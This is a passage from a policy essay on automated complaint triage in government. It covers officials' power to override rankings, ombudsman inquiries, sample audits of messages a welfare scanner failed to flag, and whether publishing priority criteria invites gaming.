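Boards of this kind tend to attract people who are already organised, and a tenant who is afraid to phone 311 is unlikely to attend a board meeting. A city could recruit some members from areas where estimates suggest that people report problems late. This would make the board more representative, but officials could still hear its advice and leave the triage weights unchanged.

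### Permission to depart from the ranking

Bovens and Zouridis proposed hardship clauses for people whose circumstances the software can't take into account, and a charter guaranteeing that a member of staff would look at a person's situation on request. Australian law already has a related principle. Officials with statutory discretion may follow a policy but must "keep their minds open for the exceptional case", a phrase that *ADM and the Machinery of Government* quotes. So if a statute let housing inspectors choose which homes to visit, a ranking they could never depart from might be unlawful in Australia.

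In Australia, aged care assessors, who assess older people with a digital application called the Integrated Assessment Tool, have had no such permission. *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the federal ombudsman found that the department responsible had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors could not change an automated result even when they thought it clinically inappropriate. The government expects to introduce a review for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, reports that a Senate committee wants immediate legislation to let assessors override the tool, because flawed scoring has severely delayed people's care.

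Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal laws, advises departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) to consider whether a person can appeal on the merits against an official's decision that replaces the computer's. In a queue, the person with most reason to appeal would be the one the official had moved down to make room for someone else, and she would not know she had been moved.

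According to the NSW Ombudsman, an official who has formal permission to reject a system's output also needs enough time, access to the information the system used, an understanding of how it works and the practical ability to reject the output. Citron proposes that officials who hear appeals explain in detail why they relied on a computer's finding, whereas officials usually have to give reasons only for disagreeing. Inspectors who used INSPECT in the Netherlands, for example, needed a supervisor's permission to depart from its result but not to follow it. If both choices required an explanation, agreeing would no longer be easier than disagreeing. In complaint triage, however, there is usually no point at which to ask for an explanation. An inspector could explain why he visited the 50 homes at the top of the list, but nobody has decided not to visit the other 950.

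Goldsmith and Yang describe the traditional objection to giving officials more discretion, which is that their decisions become less uniform and harder for auditors to compare. Officials can also use overrides to favour people they like. Citron's answer is to have the software ask officials for their reasons and the weight they gave each factor.

A city could also limit the effect on other people by reserving some capacity. If inspectors can visit 50 homes a day, the ranking might fill 45 places and leave five for people whom staff put forward. These could include staff who don't work on the queue, such as a phone operator, school nurse or housing officer, who may know something about a family that the complaint leaves out. The people the software ranked 46th to 50th would wait longer, but they would normally be near the top of the next day's list. The city could compare what inspectors found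 in the two sets of homes to learn whether staff were choosing better than the software, and record where the homes were to see which areas gained.

### Investigations that don't wait for a complaint

Every arrangement so far relies on a complainant or an official to notice that something is wrong, but a software fault may not be obvious to anyone it affects. *ADM and the Machinery of Government* raises the possibility that courts and individual complaints to an ombudsman are "too slow or individualised" to deal with systemic bias, and that governments may need outside bodies to test systems before anyone objects.

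Ombudsmen in Australia and many other countries can open an investigation on their own initiative. They could ask a city for its scores, category corrections and waiting times by area, and look for patterns that no single tenant could see. Bovens and Zouridis thought that parliaments could begin with occasional reviews of large agencies, and that this work might later become a permanent task of the national audit office or a separate authority. They noted that elected representatives have limited expertise in computer systems.

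No ombudsman or audit office appears to have published an inquiry in 2025 or 2026 into software that ranks complaints. The aged-care investigation is probably the closest. In August 2025 the federal ombudsman also reported on a system that had cancelled income support automatically, without anyone considering the job seeker's circumstances, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* (2025). In both cases someone could notice a problem, because the job seekers lost their money and the aged-care assessors could compare the result with the person in front of them. An ombudsman examining a complaints queue would have much less evidence to start from.

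An investigator also has to know that a system exists. *NSW Ombudsman maps agencies' use of ADM* (Bushell-Embling, 2024) reports that the New South Wales government's first attempt at a full list found 275 automated systems in use or planned, a number iTnews thought was probably too low. Australia's information regulator, the OAIC, recommends in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* that agencies publish the decisions for which they use automation, from simple calculators to machine learning. An agency that doesn't regard sorting as a decision could leave its triage software off such a list. Britain's transparency records avoid this problem because they cover tools that influence a decision as well as those that make one.

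The Commonwealth Ombudsman also suggests that agencies use complaints data to see how an automated system is working. That is sensible for a benefits system but partly circular for triage, because a hotline that misfiles complaints may also misfile complaints about those errors.

The objections are that ombudsmen have few technical staff, can usually only recommend changes and tend to report after the damage is done. An agency can partly address the problem of late reports by planning how it would correct errors. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants agencies to decide before launch how they would find everyone affected by a large error, and whether they would suspend decisions, make them again or waive debts. For a ranking, the equivalent would be to first visit the affected people who are still waiting. A later visit can't undo a January without heat, so a city would also have to decide whether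 to pay compensation.

### Auditing what a scanner did not flag

An ombudsman or the agency itself could begin by reviewing the messages that the software did not flag. The NSW Ombudsman recommends that agencies regularly set aside a random sample of cases for people to decide independently of the system, and that they review cases the system wrongly left unflagged as well as those it wrongly flagged.

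DWP's journal scanner shows why the sample must be large. If, for illustration, 1 per cent of its messages are urgent, the scanner misses 4,060 urgent messages a month, or about one in 470 of the roughly 1.9 million messages it doesn't flag. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged messages would contain two urgent ones on average, and about 12 per cent of such samples would contain none. A department could therefore audit a sample properly, find no urgent messages and wrongly conclude that its scanner misses none.

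A sample of 20,000 messages would contain about 43 missed urgent ones. The count would usually vary by chance between 30 and 56, so the department would estimate that between about 2,800 and 5,300 urgent messages were missed in a month. With 15,940 urgent messages found, that puts recall between 75 and 85 per cent. At two minutes a message, reading the sample would take about 670 hours, or roughly a month's work for four people. A department of DWP's size could spare the staff for this once or twice a year.

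The readers' mistakes matter more than the cost. If they wrongly marked one ordinary message in 200 as urgent, they would add about 100 false finds to the 43 real ones, and the department would think its scanner missed three times as many people as it does. A second reader should therefore check every message the first one marks, about 140 in all. Neither reader should see the scanner's score.

Most of the 20,000 messages would be routine, and sampling more heavily just below the threshold makes better use of the readers' time. Suppose 96,000 unflagged messages scored just below the threshold and contain 2,400 urgent ones, while the other 1.8 million contain the remaining 1,660. The table compares four ways to choose 20,000 messages. The margin is the range within which the estimate of 4,060 would fall about 95 per cent of the time.

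| Just below the threshold | From the rest | Urgent messages found | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen at random from all unflagged messages | | 43 | ±1,200 |
| 4,000 | 16,000 | 115 | ±970 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 259 | ±1,100 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 500 | No estimate for the rest |

To estimate the total for the whole month, the department must weight the urgent messages it finds. In the second row, each one from just below the threshold stands for 24 (96,000/4,000), and each one from the rest stands for about 110. This design gives a better estimate than the purely random sample and finds nearly three times as many urgent messages. From these, the designers can see what a slightly lower threshold would find and which phrases the model gives too little weight. If the department samples the current day's messages, it can also make 115 phone calls to people who may be in danger.

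Going further in this direction produces more examples but a worse estimate, because so few of the messages then come from the 1.8 million that the scanner rated as safe. Those 1.8 million include the model's worst errors, such as a suicidal message with none of the usual key words. In the second row, only about 15 of the 115 examples found come from them.

Even a good sample provides little information about small groups. If a random sample of 20,000 messages included about 40 that the scanner missed, and one in 20 of those was in Welsh, it would contain only about two missed Welsh messages, too few to tell whether the scanner does worse in Welsh. The department would have to draw a separate sample of Welsh messages. Sampling would still leave out messages that people were afraid to send.

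### Whether people would game a published ranking

The usual argument against telling people how a ranking works is that they will write whatever moves them up. This does happen, as with the Beijing callers who learned which phrases make a complaint look urgent, and honest people in greater need lose out.

An invented example shows how large the loss might be. Of 1,000 heating complaints, 100 are urgent. The software flags 200 complaints, 90 of them urgent, and the city can make 200 visits. If nobody games the system, inspectors reach 90 of the 100 urgent households. Suppose the city then publishes the exact phrases that raise a score. The ten urgent households that the software missed use them, but so do 100 households whose complaints are not urgent. The software now flags 310 complaints, and if inspectors choose 200 of them at random, they reach about 65 urgent households.

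Keeping the phrases secret works better than telling everyone only while they stay secret. If 50 people whose complaints are not urgent learn them from a friend or an online video, the software flags 250 complaints and inspectors reach 72 urgent households. If 100 people learn them, inspectors reach 60, fewer than if the city had told everyone. The people who learn first are also more likely to have an adviser, to know somebody at the city or to have complained often, so a secret rule gives them a further advantage over tenants who just describe what is wrong.

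The numbers change if the city publishes the circumstances that give a complaint priority but not the phrases that do. It could announce that it puts homes with babies, people over 75 or indoor temperatures below 55°F first. An inspector can check each of these at the door, so a false claim would work only once. The announcement would also improve the information the city receives, because a tenant with a newborn may not mention the child in a complaint about a radiator if nobody has told her that it matters.

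Some circumstances, such as suicidal thoughts, are harder to check, but few people would lie about those to get a welfare call. Gaming is a bigger risk when the claim is hard to check and the reward is valuable, such as an early repair for a tenant who says damp is making her ill.

Citron would publish the code of most government systems but might exempt the American "No Fly" list, where public safety could outweigh the benefits of openness. Secrecy is much harder to justify for pothole repairs and boiler inspections. A city could reasonably keep exact word weights and thresholds from the public, as long as an ombudsman or auditor could see them, but it has a weak case for hiding the categories, the order of priority or the expected wait. Amsterdam has published its classifier's software. Residents gain very little by tricking it, because it chooses which office handles a complaint and doesn't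 set the complaint's place in a queue.

A city that is still worried could first publish its criteria in one borough and have inspectors there and elsewhere record how often complaints turn out to contain false claims. If the share rose only in the borough with published criteria, the city could estimate how many wasted visits publication causes and compare that with the number of urgent households that had begun to mention the details that made their cases urgent.
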